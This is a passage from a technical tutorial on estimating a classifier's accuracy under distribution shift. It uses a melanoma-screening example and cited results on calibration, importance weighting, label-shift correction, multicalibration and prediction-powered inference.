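| What stays the same | How often lesions with and without the feature are melanomas | How often melanomas and moles have the feature |
| Share of melanomas | 70% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.810 |

Average confidence equals accuracy under the first explanation and is 6 points too high under the second. Both explanations predict the same unlabelled photographs, so collecting tens of thousands more wouldn't show which one is correct.

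Example 1 in Garg and colleagues' paper makes the same point with continuous inputs. The inputs from each of two classes follow a bell curve, and class 0 makes up a share $\alpha$ of the source. On the target, the inputs look like a mixture of the same two curves with a different share, $\beta$. This could be a label shift, in which class 0's share changed from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, or a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changed but the probability of each label given the input stayed the same. Each explanation implies an error rate for the classifier.

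The paper claims that the two error rates differ for every classifier, which goes too far. Its derivation gives the same sign to two terms that should have opposite signs. Let $q_0(x)$ and $q_1(x)$ be the two bell curves. The corrected difference is

$$\text{error}_{\text{covariate}} - \text{error}_{\text{label}} = (\alpha - \beta)\left(\int_{\hat{Y} = 1} \frac{q_0(x)\,q_1(x)}{p_S(x)}\,dx - \int_{\hat{Y} = 0} \frac{q_0(x)\,q_1(x)}{p_S(x)}\,dx\right)$$

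The first integral measures how much the two classes overlap among inputs for which the classifier predicts class 1, and the second measures the overlap among inputs for which it predicts class 0. If the classes are equally common on the source and the classifier's threshold lies halfway between the two curves, the integrals are equal and both explanations give the same error rate. This is the continuous counterpart of the symmetric melanoma problem. The error rates differ for most other classifiers, and the corollary requires only one such classifier, so the slip doesn't affect it.

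Accuracy can be calculated again under an assumption that leaves only one possible explanation. Under covariate shift, $p_T(y \mid x)$ is the same as on the source, provided the target has no new inputs. Under label shift, the new class frequencies can be calculated from the inputs, provided no class's input distribution is a mixture of the others'. In the melanoma example, if a share $\pi$ of the lesions are melanomas, the share with an irregular border is $0.10 + 0.70\pi$, so a share of 73% gives $\pi = 0.90$.

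Some weaker assumptions also suffice. Garg and colleagues extend both cases to a summary of the input that contains everything relevant to the label, so changes in the rest of the input don't matter. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the class frequencies and a few input features to change together and proves that accuracy is still identifiable.

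Choosing between such assumptions requires information beyond the unlabelled photographs, such as knowledge of how patients reach the second hospital. A few labels from a well-chosen group of lesions can also settle the choice. Of the lesions without an irregular border, 82% are moles under a covariate shift and 33% under a label shift. Among 20 biopsies from that group, the second hospital should expect about 16 moles in the first case and about 7 in the second.

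## How large the gap has been in tests on shifted data

In theory, a shift can leave average confidence exactly right or make it almost completely wrong as an estimate of accuracy. To measure the error in practice, researchers take labeled shifted data, compute the estimate without using the labels, and then compare it with the actual accuracy. They usually report the mean absolute error (MAE) over several test sets. If an estimate is 4 percentage points too high on one set and 2 points too low on another, the MAE is 3 points. The MAE therefore doesn't show the direction of the errors or the size of the largest one.

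Average confidence can't exceed 100%, so it can't overestimate accuracy on the shifted data by more than the classifier's error rate on that data. If a classifier is still right 97% of the time after a shift, the overestimate is at most 3 percentage points.

Some early work measured calibration rather than the gap itself. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested the calibration methods of the time on shifted data. According to Guillory and colleagues, the study found that these methods seldom kept networks well calibrated, and that ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, did best.

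### ImageNet networks on new photographs, drawings and corrupted images

Guillory and colleagues tested average confidence directly, using 12 networks trained on ImageNet. Their test data fell into three groups:

- Six sets with natural shifts, which come from how people collected the images. Three are versions of ImageNet-V2, which repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure. The others contain video frames, sketches and the renditions of ImageNet-R.
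- Synthetic shifts, for which a program adds blur, noise or other damage to ordinary ImageNet photographs at five strengths.
- ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers chose because ImageNet classifiers tend to get them wrong.

| Test data | Average fall in accuracy (points) | MAE of average confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | 23 | 9.2 |
| Synthetic shifts | 33 | 7.6 |
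| ImageNet-A | 87 | 47.6 |

The middle column is also the error someone would make by assuming that accuracy had not changed. Even without any correction to the confidences, averaging them removed about 60% of that error on natural shifts and 77% on synthetic ones. An error of 9 points is still large for someone deciding whether to use a classifier. (The paper's supplement gives 8.7 points for natural shifts, a small discrepancy with the main text.)

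The 7.6 points are for one group of corruptions, mostly kinds of blur. The error was 9.2 points on the other group, which includes noise, snow, fog and compression, so the lower figure doesn't show that synthetic damage is easier to deal with than natural change.

The error also varied widely among the natural shifts. It was below 5 points on the video frames and on one version of ImageNet-V2, and much higher on the sketches and renditions. If the average for natural shifts weights all six sets equally, the other four must have averaged more than 11 points.

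On ImageNet-A, accuracy fell by 87 points, so at most 13% of the predictions were right on average. The MAE of 48 points must therefore consist mostly of overestimates, and average confidence was probably between 50% and 60%. Few real shifts are this bad, because ImageNet-A was built from images that a classifier got wrong, and few people collect data that way. A clinic that received only the cases another program had failed on might come close.

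### How much of the error source calibration removes

Without correction, a model's confidences can be wrong even on unshifted data. To separate this error from the effect of shift, Garg and colleagues measured the error of average confidence before and after temperature scaling on labelled source data. They used a 121-layer DenseNet for most of the images, a small language model, DistilBERT, for text, and a simple fully connected network for handwritten digits. They averaged each result over four training runs.

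The test data include four collections called BREEDS, which group ImageNet's classes into broader ones. Researchers can then train a network on some members of a broad class and test it on others. For example, a network might learn "dog" from terriers and spaniels and then be tested on greyhounds. Two of the collections, ENTITY-30 and LIVING-17, have 30 and 17 broad classes.

| Data and shift | MAE before scaling (points) | MAE after scaling (points) | Share removed |
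|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, natural | 8.01 | 2.38 | 70% |
| ImageNet, natural | 18.13 | 6.02 | 67% |
| CIFAR-10, natural | 9.88 | 6.89 | 30% |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 24.62 | 8.51 | 65% |
| Online comments (CivilComments), natural | 16.76 | 11.03 | 34% |
| Satellite images (FMoW), natural | 33.53 | 12.84 | 62% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), natural | 21.17 | 14.81 | 30% |
| LIVING-17, familiar subpopulations | 18.32 | 10.46 | 43% |
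| LIVING-17, new subpopulations | 35.67 | 26.11 | 27% |
| ENTITY-30, familiar subpopulations | 28.82 | 14.30 | 50% |
| ENTITY-30, new subpopulations | 44.02 | 26.27 | 40% |

Temperature scaling reduced the error in every case Garg and colleagues report, so there is little reason to average uncorrected confidences when labelled source data are available. It removed about two thirds of the error on Amazon reviews, ImageNet and the satellite images. Most of the error on these datasets therefore came from miscalibration already present on the source data, rather than from the shift.

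The largest gaps after scaling came from new subpopulations. In the four BREEDS collections, average confidence still differed from accuracy by 22 to 30 points, or 56% to 73% of the gap before scaling. For every other kind of shift in the study, the remaining gap was at most about 16 points.

Garg and colleagues applied natural and synthetic shifts to both familiar and new subpopulations, so we can estimate how much the new subpopulations added to the error. After scaling, the error was 11 to 16 points larger with the new ones. The labelled source photographs contain no greyhounds, so we can't use them to measure how often the network is right about greyhounds at a given confidence.

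Most of the error can also remain after scaling when the shift doesn't involve new subpopulations. Scaling removed only about a third of it on the online comments, the digits and CIFAR-10. The error before scaling does not reliably predict the error after it. The satellite images had a larger error than the digits before scaling, but a smaller one afterward. Measuring either error requires target labels.

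The uncorrected error for ImageNet under natural shifts is 18.1 points here, about twice what Guillory and colleagues found. The test sets overlap only partly, and the networks differ. Doubling a network's logits changes its average confidence but not its accuracy, so the error measured on one uncalibrated network is a poor guide to the error on another. The figures after scaling are more informative, although they too come mainly from one network design.

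### Calibration under real shifts: the 2025 picture

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied a wider range of networks and corrections. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. In these four, the shifts were like those the second hospital faces:

- breast density in mammograms, with one scanner for training and other scanners or image types for testing
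- chest X-rays, with training and test images from different collections
- diabetic eye disease, with images from the US, India and France, taken with anything from high-quality scanners to mobile phones
- tissue slides, with different staining at different hospitals

The other four tasks used wildlife cameras in new places, drawings in place of photographs, and two of the BREEDS collections.

The ECE measured on the target data is an upper bound on the error of average confidence. So a method that lowers the target ECE lowers this bound, but not necessarily the actual error.

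Pretraining gave the clearest improvement. Foundation models, which are trained on very large general datasets and then fine-tuned for a particular task, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. The size of the foundation models doesn't explain this, because larger networks tended to be worse calibrated among those trained from scratch. A pretrained vision transformer was also better calibrated than one of the same design without pretraining.

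Corrections still helped the pretrained models. For single networks, adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set, about one for every ten source images, helped most. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, even for the medical tasks, and labeled each one with equal probability for every class. Plain temperature scaling with these images worked at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data.

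A simple case shows what the extra images do. Suppose a two-class network gives the same confidence to every image, textures included, and is right on 85% of the source images. Temperature scaling on the source images alone sets the confidence to 0.85. With one texture for every ten source images, the best value is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.85 + 1 \times 0.5}{11} = 0.818$$

If accuracy at the second hospital is 80%, the estimate is now about 2 points too high instead of 5. But at the first hospital, where it used to be exact, it is now 3 points too low. The textures contain no information about the second hospital. They lower confidence everywhere, which improves the estimate if accuracy at each confidence level has fallen and otherwise makes it worse.

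Roschewitz and colleagues found that on five of the eight tasks, the methods with the lowest ECE on shifted data tended to have a higher ECE on source data. A hospital that uses such a method should therefore expect its calibration check on source photographs to look worse, which wouldn't be evidence that the method failed.

### Ensembles and changes to training

Ensembles improved calibration on both source and shifted data, partly because the confidence of an averaged prediction can't be higher than the average of the separate confidences. For example, when two networks choose between "mole" and "melanoma", and one gives "mole" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives "melanoma" 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each class. If they both give the same class 0.9, the confidence stays at 0.9. So an ensemble's confidence falls on inputs where its members disagree, even if no one has labeled those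 inputs.

Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than applying it to the averaged prediction. On source data, the reverse was true for five of the tasks. These results are consistent with the arithmetic, since averaging lowers confidence and scaling afterward raises it again to match source accuracy.

For ensembles, adding the texture images often made calibration worse, even on shifted data. Averaging already lowers confidence, so lowering it again may make the ensemble underconfident. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each calibrated with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging.

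Roschewitz and colleagues also tried training methods that discourage high confidence. Combining two of them, label smoothing and entropy regularisation, halved the ECE of uncorrected networks on the BREEDS tasks. But after a correction such as temperature scaling, none of these methods consistently did better than standard training.

### A language model with nearly constant confidence

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) give more recent figures in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, for a language model that answers multiple-choice questions, with the answer options as its classes. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions (ARC-Easy) and tested it on ARC-Easy and three other datasets, without correcting its confidences.

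| Test questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Accuracy plus ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (source) | 92.8 | 6.5 | 99 |
| SciQ, other science questions | 92.4 | 6.7 | 99 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 79.8 | 18.3 | 98 |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 72.1 | 25.4 | 97 |

Accuracy fell by 21 points between the first row and the last. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the last column is its average confidence, which fell by only 2 points. Average confidence would then have looked like a fairly good estimate of accuracy on SciQ, but only because accuracy there was almost the same as on the source.

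The shift is not the main reason for the high ECE on the harder science questions, because the ECE was still 17.2% when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ARC-Challenge itself. Their training method, which keeps the model's predictions close to its predictions early in fine-tuning, reduced the ECE on ARC-Easy to 1.7%. But that model's ECE was 9.3% on ARC-Challenge and 12.5% on CommonsenseQA. So even with a low ECE on the source data, average confidence could still have a large error on new questions.

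### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies linked items, such as papers that cite one another, using the features of each item and its neighbours. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) works out the exact effect of a shift for a simplified network of this type.

The important quantity is homophily, $h$, the share of links that join two items of the same class. With two classes, averaging the neighbours' features gives a signal proportional to $h - (1 - h) = 2h - 1$, because neighbours of the other class cancel out neighbours of the same class. If the network is calibrated on the source, a prediction with logit $t$ has confidence $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. On the target, its accuracy is $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where

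$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_T - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_S(1 - h_S)\rho\big)}{(2h_S - 1)\,\big(1 + 4h_T(1 - h_T)\rho\big)}$$

Here $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the source and target homophily, and $\rho$ is the strength of the features' signal relative to their noise. The network is overconfident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1. With $h_S = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$, as in Bahi's simulations, predictions with 0.80 confidence would have the following accuracies.

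| Target homophily | $\kappa$ | Accuracy at confidence 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.61 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 (same as source) | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The simulations matched the formula. As the target's homophily moved away from the source's, the ECE rose from 0.004 to 0.25.

Bahi then added noise to the features of five benchmark graphs. He calls this a covariate shift, but noise usually changes the probability of each class given the observed features, so it doesn't fit the definition used here.

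| Graph | ECE without correction | ECE with temperature fitted on source | ECE with temperature fitted on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The temperature fitted on the source improved calibration on four graphs and worsened it on roman-empire. The last column shows that, on each graph, a single temperature would have been enough to calibrate the network if target labels had been available to choose it. The low figures for "questions" are unsurprising, because accuracy there was about 97%, which left little room for overconfidence.

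Bahi also tried to choose the temperature without labels, by estimating target accuracy from other statistics and making average confidence match the estimate. On all five graphs, this gave a higher ECE than leaving the confidences unchanged. On amazon-ratings, the estimated accuracy was 81% but the true accuracy was 38%, and the ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432. The theory is for a linear network in a simple random graph, so the formula should not be expected to be exact for other networks.

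### Which way the error usually goes

Average confidence usually exceeds accuracy after a shift. Guillory and colleagues report that accuracy estimates based on confidence were too high for nearly every combination of network and natural shift. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also describes overconfidence as the typical failure on shifted images. It attributes this to networks learning to rely on fine visual detail, such as texture and noise, that differs between cameras and conditions.

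The choice of test data partly explains this. Researchers who study shifts mostly collect data on which classifiers do worse. For example, all 12 of Guillory and colleagues' networks lost accuracy on all three groups of test data. Average confidence is too low when target inputs are easier than source inputs with the same confidence, as would have happened at the second hospital if most of its photographs had been sharp.

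In Bahi's simulations, the source-calibrated network became underconfident when the target graph had higher homophily than the source, because the features of neighbouring nodes had become more informative than the network's confidences implied. I know of no comparable result among the image tests above, so underconfidence after a shift is possible but much less well documented than overconfidence.

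The direction of the gap also depends on the network's calibration on the source data. Suppose a network's confidences are 7 points too low on the source, as can happen with newer designs such as ConvNeXt. If a shift lowers accuracy by 7 points at every confidence level, the uncorrected average confidence will equal accuracy on the shifted data. If the shift lowers accuracy by 20 points instead, the average confidence will be 13 points too high. Correcting the confidences on the source first would make the average 7 points too high in the first case and 20 points too high in the second.

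This probably explains the result on roman-empire, where the network was underconfident by 7 points with little noise and overconfident by 57 points with the most noise. The gap therefore changed sign, although Bahi writes that it never does. Fitting a temperature on the source data would have raised the confidences before the noise made them too high. This may also be why Hekler and colleagues found that source calibration can worsen calibration under a severe shift.

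## Correcting the estimate with a known kind of shift or a few labels

A temperature fitted at the first hospital contains no information about the second. We can get some from the second hospital's unlabelled photographs, but only by assuming something about what changed, because no method works for every shift. Covariate shift and label shift each have a standard correction. If we can't justify either assumption, the second hospital can label a random sample of its photographs.

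### Covariate shift: weighting the source labels

Under a covariate shift, the probability $m(x)$ that the prediction on input $x$ is correct is the same at both hospitals, and only the frequency of each input changes. The density ratio, also called the importance weight, is the factor by which an input becomes more or less common:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

Replacing $p_T(x)$ with $p_S(x)\,w(x)$ turns target accuracy into an average over the source, where we have labels:

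$$\text{accuracy}_T = \sum_x p_T(x)\,m(x) = \sum_x p_S(x)\,w(x)\,m(x) = E_S\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y = \hat{Y}\}\big]$$

For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals. To estimate the last expression, we don't need the confidences. We add up the weights of the labelled source photographs that the classifier got right and divide by the total number of labelled source photographs.

In the earlier example, half of the first hospital's photographs at a confidence of 0.8 were blurred, and 90% were blurred at the second.

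| Photographs | Share at first hospital | Share at second hospital | Weight | Accuracy | Share × weight × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 50% | 10% | 0.2 | 95% | 0.095 |
| Blurred | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 65% | 0.585 |
| All | | | | | 0.680 |

The result is the true target accuracy, while average confidence stays at 0.80. We can also recalibrate with the weights by counting each source photograph $w(x)$ times when we fit the correction, which changes the confidence of 0.8 to 0.68. According to Dong and colleagues, most methods for calibrating under covariate shift work this way.

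The usual way to estimate the weights, which *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) describes, is to train a second model to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the training data contain equally many of each and the model gives $x$ a probability $e(x)$ of coming from the source, the weight of $x$ is $(1 - e(x))/e(x)$. A blurred photograph comes from the first hospital with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357, so its weight is 0.643 / 0.357 = 1.8.

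This second model can miss the difference that matters. If it uses only brightness, and both hospitals' photographs are equally bright, it gives every photograph a weight of 1, and the estimate is 0.80, the source accuracy.

Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If only 1% of the source photographs are blurred but all the target photographs are, blurred photographs have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0. Among 1,000 labelled source photographs, about 10 then determine the whole estimate. If accuracy on blurred photographs is 65%, the estimate's standard error is about 25 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 1,000 reduces this only to about 15 points. *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes* describes both problems in medicine, where researchers reweight the participants of a clinical trial to resemble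 the wider population. Reweighting needs a correct model of who takes part, and it can be highly unstable when some kinds of people almost never do.

If the second hospital's camera produces kinds of images that the first hospital never had, no labelled photograph can represent them. The weighted average can still be computed, but it describes only the kinds of photograph that both hospitals have. High-resolution images make this worse, because a network trained to tell the hospitals apart can often identify the camera from details unrelated to the diagnosis. It then assigns almost every source photograph to the first hospital with near certainty, and the weights become useless even if the diagnostic classifier works equally well with both cameras.

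### The Expectation consistency loss

Dong and colleagues avoid weights by retraining the classifier. They use their Expectation consistency condition, which requires the average of $m(x)$ at each confidence level to be the same on source and target. Their Expectation consistency loss penalises differences between the two averages. In the version for argmax calibration, training has four parts:

1. Train an extra output of the network on labelled source data to estimate $m(x)$.
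2. Sort source and target inputs into bins by confidence.
3. In each bin, find the absolute difference between the average estimated $m(x)$ on the source and on the target.
4. Weight these differences by each bin's share of the target inputs, add them up, and adjust the network to reduce the sum along with its ordinary classification loss.

In practice, each input belongs partly to several neighbouring bins, because a network can't learn from a hard boundary between bins. None of the steps needs target labels.

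When sharp and blurred photographs both get a confidence of 0.8, the averages are 0.80 on the source and 0.68 on the target, so the loss is 0.12. The network can bring the loss to zero by giving sharp photographs a confidence of 0.95 and blurred ones 0.65. Average confidence at the second hospital is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68.

Dong and colleagues tested the loss on digits, on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects) and on sketches of ImageNet classes. The table shows the target ECE in percent for some of their networks. TransCal uses importance weights, and PseudoCal blends images to imitate target data. The last column shows the ECE after calibration with target labels.

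| Target and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | TransCal | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS digits, ResNet20 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN), LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN), DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 0.9 |
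| PACS cartoons, DenseNet121 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

The new loss did best or nearly best in most of the tests. But on the house numbers, an ECE of 21.5% or 38.4% still allows a large error in average confidence. The source data for that test were handwritten digits, which look little like photographs of house numbers. The extra output learns $m(x)$ from source labels alone, so on unfamiliar target inputs it can only extrapolate. The method doesn't divide by $p_S(x)$, but it still depends on the source data being informative about the target.

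Retraining also changes the predictions, so the resulting estimate is for the retrained classifier, not the one the hospital started with. In these tests, retraining changed accuracy by between −1.5 and +2.1 points. The classifier has to be retrained for each new hospital.

### Multicalibration: preparing for many shifts at once

The first hospital could also prepare for many possible shifts before it knows the target. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a measure of fairness. If a lender gave everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan, the predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration requires calibration on every group in a chosen collection, such as all the groups that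 a small decision tree can pick out. The groups may overlap.

Kim and colleagues realised that protecting many groups also protects estimates for many target populations. For averages, they need only a weaker condition called multiaccuracy. Applied to accuracy, it says that for every function $c$ in the chosen collection,

$$\Big|E_S\big[c(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y = \hat{Y}\} - C)\big]\Big| \le \alpha$$

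where $\alpha$ is a small permitted error. If $c$ is 1 on blurred photographs and 0 on the rest, the condition limits the difference between average confidence and accuracy on blurred photographs. If the collection contains the density ratio $w$ of some covariate shift, we can put $w$ in place of $c$. Weighting by $w$ turns source averages into target averages, so the condition becomes

$$\big|\text{accuracy}_T - \text{AC}_T\big| \le \alpha$$

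Average confidence is then a good estimate of accuracy on that target and on every other target whose density ratio is in the collection. *HappyMap* (2023) states the same requirement for such estimates. If the collection contains only an approximation $c$ to the ratio, the error grows by at most $E_S[|w(X) - c(X)|]$.

An algorithm achieves this using only labelled source data. It searches the collection for a function on which the predictions are biased, corrects the predictions there, and repeats until it finds no more. Any hospital can then average the corrected confidences on its own photographs. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites work in which multicalibrated predictors did as well as reweighting under covariate shift, and often better.

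Multicalibration needs more labels and computation than ordinary calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a general algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. They also show that for structured collections of groups, the task is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that does slightly better than chance even when no rule fits the labels perfectly.

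*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of labelled examples needed for multicalibration, which requires calibration within each group, grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ in the worst case, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted calibration error. For ordinary calibration it grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many examples for multicalibration, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The eightfold increase applies when the number of groups can grow as the permitted error shrinks. With a fixed list of groups, the increase is fourfold, although each added group may double the number of examples needed.

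The same paper's measure of error multiplies the miscalibration in a group by the group's share of the data. With an error of 0.01, confidence can therefore be off by 20 percentage points in a group that makes up 5% of the source data. If the second hospital's photographs all belong to that group, the estimate for that hospital could be wrong by 20 points.

A hospital that buys a classifier advertised as multicalibrated may also struggle to check the claim. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor.

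Someone also has to choose the functions in the collection. If none of them can detect blur, the collection doesn't protect against blur, and no collection helps with images that never occur in the source distribution. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the idea to concept shift, but the functions must then include density ratios over inputs and labels together, so whoever chooses them must in effect foresee how the labels might change.

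### Label shift: estimating the new class frequencies

A label shift leaves far less to estimate, because the only unknowns are the new class frequencies. In the melanoma example, the classifier predicts melanoma for the 80% of melanomas and 10% of moles that have an irregular border. At the second hospital, it predicted melanoma for 73% of lesions, so the new share of melanomas was $\pi = (0.73 - 0.10)/(0.80 - 0.10) = 0.90$ and the accuracy was 0.81. As with importance weighting, we don't need the confidences.

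With more classes, the first hospital records how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class, in a table called the confusion matrix. The second hospital counts its predictions and solves one equation per class. The solution is reliable only if the classifier separates the classes well. In the two-class example, a 1-point error in the 73% changes $\pi$ by 1 / 0.70, or 1.4 points. If 45% of melanomas and 40% of moles had irregular borders, the same error would change $\pi$ by 20 points.

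We can also use Bayes' rule to correct the probabilities themselves. We multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for melanoma and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for mole. A lesion without an irregular border had probabilities of 0.182 for melanoma and 0.818 for mole. Multiplying gives 0.327 and 0.164, which rescale to 0.667 and 0.333.

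| Original prediction | Share at second hospital | Corrected probability of the original prediction | Highest corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 73% | 0.986 | 0.986 (melanoma) |
| Mole | 27% | 0.333 | 0.667 (melanoma) |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The first average, 0.81, is the accuracy of the hospital's existing classifier. The second, 0.90, is the accuracy of a new classifier that predicts the class with the highest corrected probability, which here is melanoma for every lesion. Using the average of the new maximum probabilities as the existing classifier's accuracy would therefore overestimate it by 9 percentage points.

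Another method, expectation maximisation (EM), estimates the frequencies from the probabilities. We start from the source frequencies, correct every lesion's probabilities as above, and take the average corrected probability of each class as the new estimate of its frequency. Then we repeat the correction with the new estimates. In the example, the estimated share of melanomas rises from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.78 and 0.83, and eventually settles at 0.90.

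Zhang and colleagues report that EM with a suitable calibration method was more accurate than the confusion-matrix approach in earlier tests. But EM needs all the class probabilities to be right, so argmax calibration isn't enough. They propose an alternative that first counts the most confident predictions as if they were labels. It then works through the less confident ones, correcting each with the class frequencies counted so far. Because it doesn't average probabilities, it needs only a weaker form of calibration. It consistently did better than EM in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, it assumes that the most confident predictions are almost all correct, and a change of camera could make that false.

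Under label shift, we can bound the accuracy on the target without any target data. Zhang and colleagues note that it can't fall below the share of cases recognised in the worst-recognised class, because overall accuracy is an average of each class's share, weighted by class frequency. For the same reason, it can't rise above the share in the best-recognised class. The melanoma classifier's accuracy must therefore be between 80% and 90%, whatever the new frequencies.

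The correction assumes a label shift. If the 73% came from a covariate shift instead, the correction would replace an exact estimate with one that is 6 points too low. The data can sometimes rule out a label shift. For example, if 85% of predictions were melanoma, the equation would give $\pi = 1.07$, which is impossible, so something other than the class frequencies must have changed. But a plausible value of $\pi$ doesn't confirm the assumption.

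### A few labels from the target

A random sample of labelled target cases removes the need to assume any kind of shift. Let $Z$ be 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second hospital averages the confidence over all its photographs, then adds the average of $Z - C$ over the labelled ones:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Z_j - C_j)$$

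Suppose the average confidence is 0.82 over 10,000 photographs. Among the 200 with a biopsy result, the average confidence is 0.81 and 150 predictions are correct, so the accuracy is 0.75. The estimated accuracy over all 10,000 is 0.82 + (0.75 − 0.81) = 0.76. This is 1 point higher than the accuracy on the biopsied lesions because their average confidence happened to be 1 point below the overall average.

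The expected value of the first term is $\text{AC}_T$ and that of the second is $\text{accuracy}_T - \text{AC}_T$. They add up to the accuracy, however badly calibrated the classifier is. If the labelled and unlabelled samples are independent, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(C)}{M} + \frac{\text{Var}(Z - C)}{n}}$$

With many unlabelled cases, the first term is close to zero. Using the confidences then reduces the number of labels we need only to the extent that $\text{Var}(Z - C)$ is smaller than $\text{Var}(Z)$, the variance we would have if we just counted correct answers.

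The unlabelled photographs save few labels. For the calibrated classifier with confidence levels of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, the two variances are 0.139 and 0.160. With 200 labels and 10,000 unlabelled photographs, the standard error is 0.0264, compared with 0.0283 from counting alone. About 30 extra labels would reduce it by the same amount. The saving would be larger if the classifier gave 61% of its predictions a confidence of 0.99 and the rest 0.50, but still only 36% of the labels. A calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy is unlikely to be much sharper than that.

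Confidences that don't predict correctness make the estimate worse than using the labels alone. If $C$ had the same variance of 0.021 but were uncorrelated with $Z$, $\text{Var}(Z - C)$ would be 0.160 + 0.021 = 0.181, compared with 0.160 for $\text{Var}(Z)$. We can prevent this by multiplying every confidence in the formula by a constant. With the best constant and very many unlabelled cases, the variance per label is $\text{Var}(Z)\,(1 - \rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $C$ and $Z$, and this is never larger than $\text{Var}(Z)$. In practice, though, we also have to estimate the constant from the labelled sample.

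The hospital can reduce the variance a little further by choosing which cases to label. A prediction with confidence 0.60 is less certain to be right or wrong than one with confidence 0.95, so labelling it is more informative. In the calibrated example, labelling more of the low-confidence cases and then weighting each confidence level by its share of all photographs lowers the variance from 0.139 to 0.125.

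### Prediction-powered inference

The same estimator works with any prediction in place of $C$. This general form is called prediction-powered inference, and people now use it to evaluate language models, with a second model as the judge. The judge marks every answer right or wrong, and people mark a small sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size and gives its variance. By that formula, if 80% of answers are right and the judge marks 90% of both right and wrong answers correctly, the variance per human label is 0.096, compared with 0.160 without the judge. The same precision therefore takes 40% fewer human labels, a much larger reduction than the confidences gave in the example above.

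*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict which of two model answers people would prefer. GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time, but the correlation between its labels and theirs was only 0.18. A judge this weak could reduce the variance by only about 3%, since 0.18² is about 0.03. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a generalised version of the method, by Zou, Witten and Williamson, for evaluating two-class classifiers.

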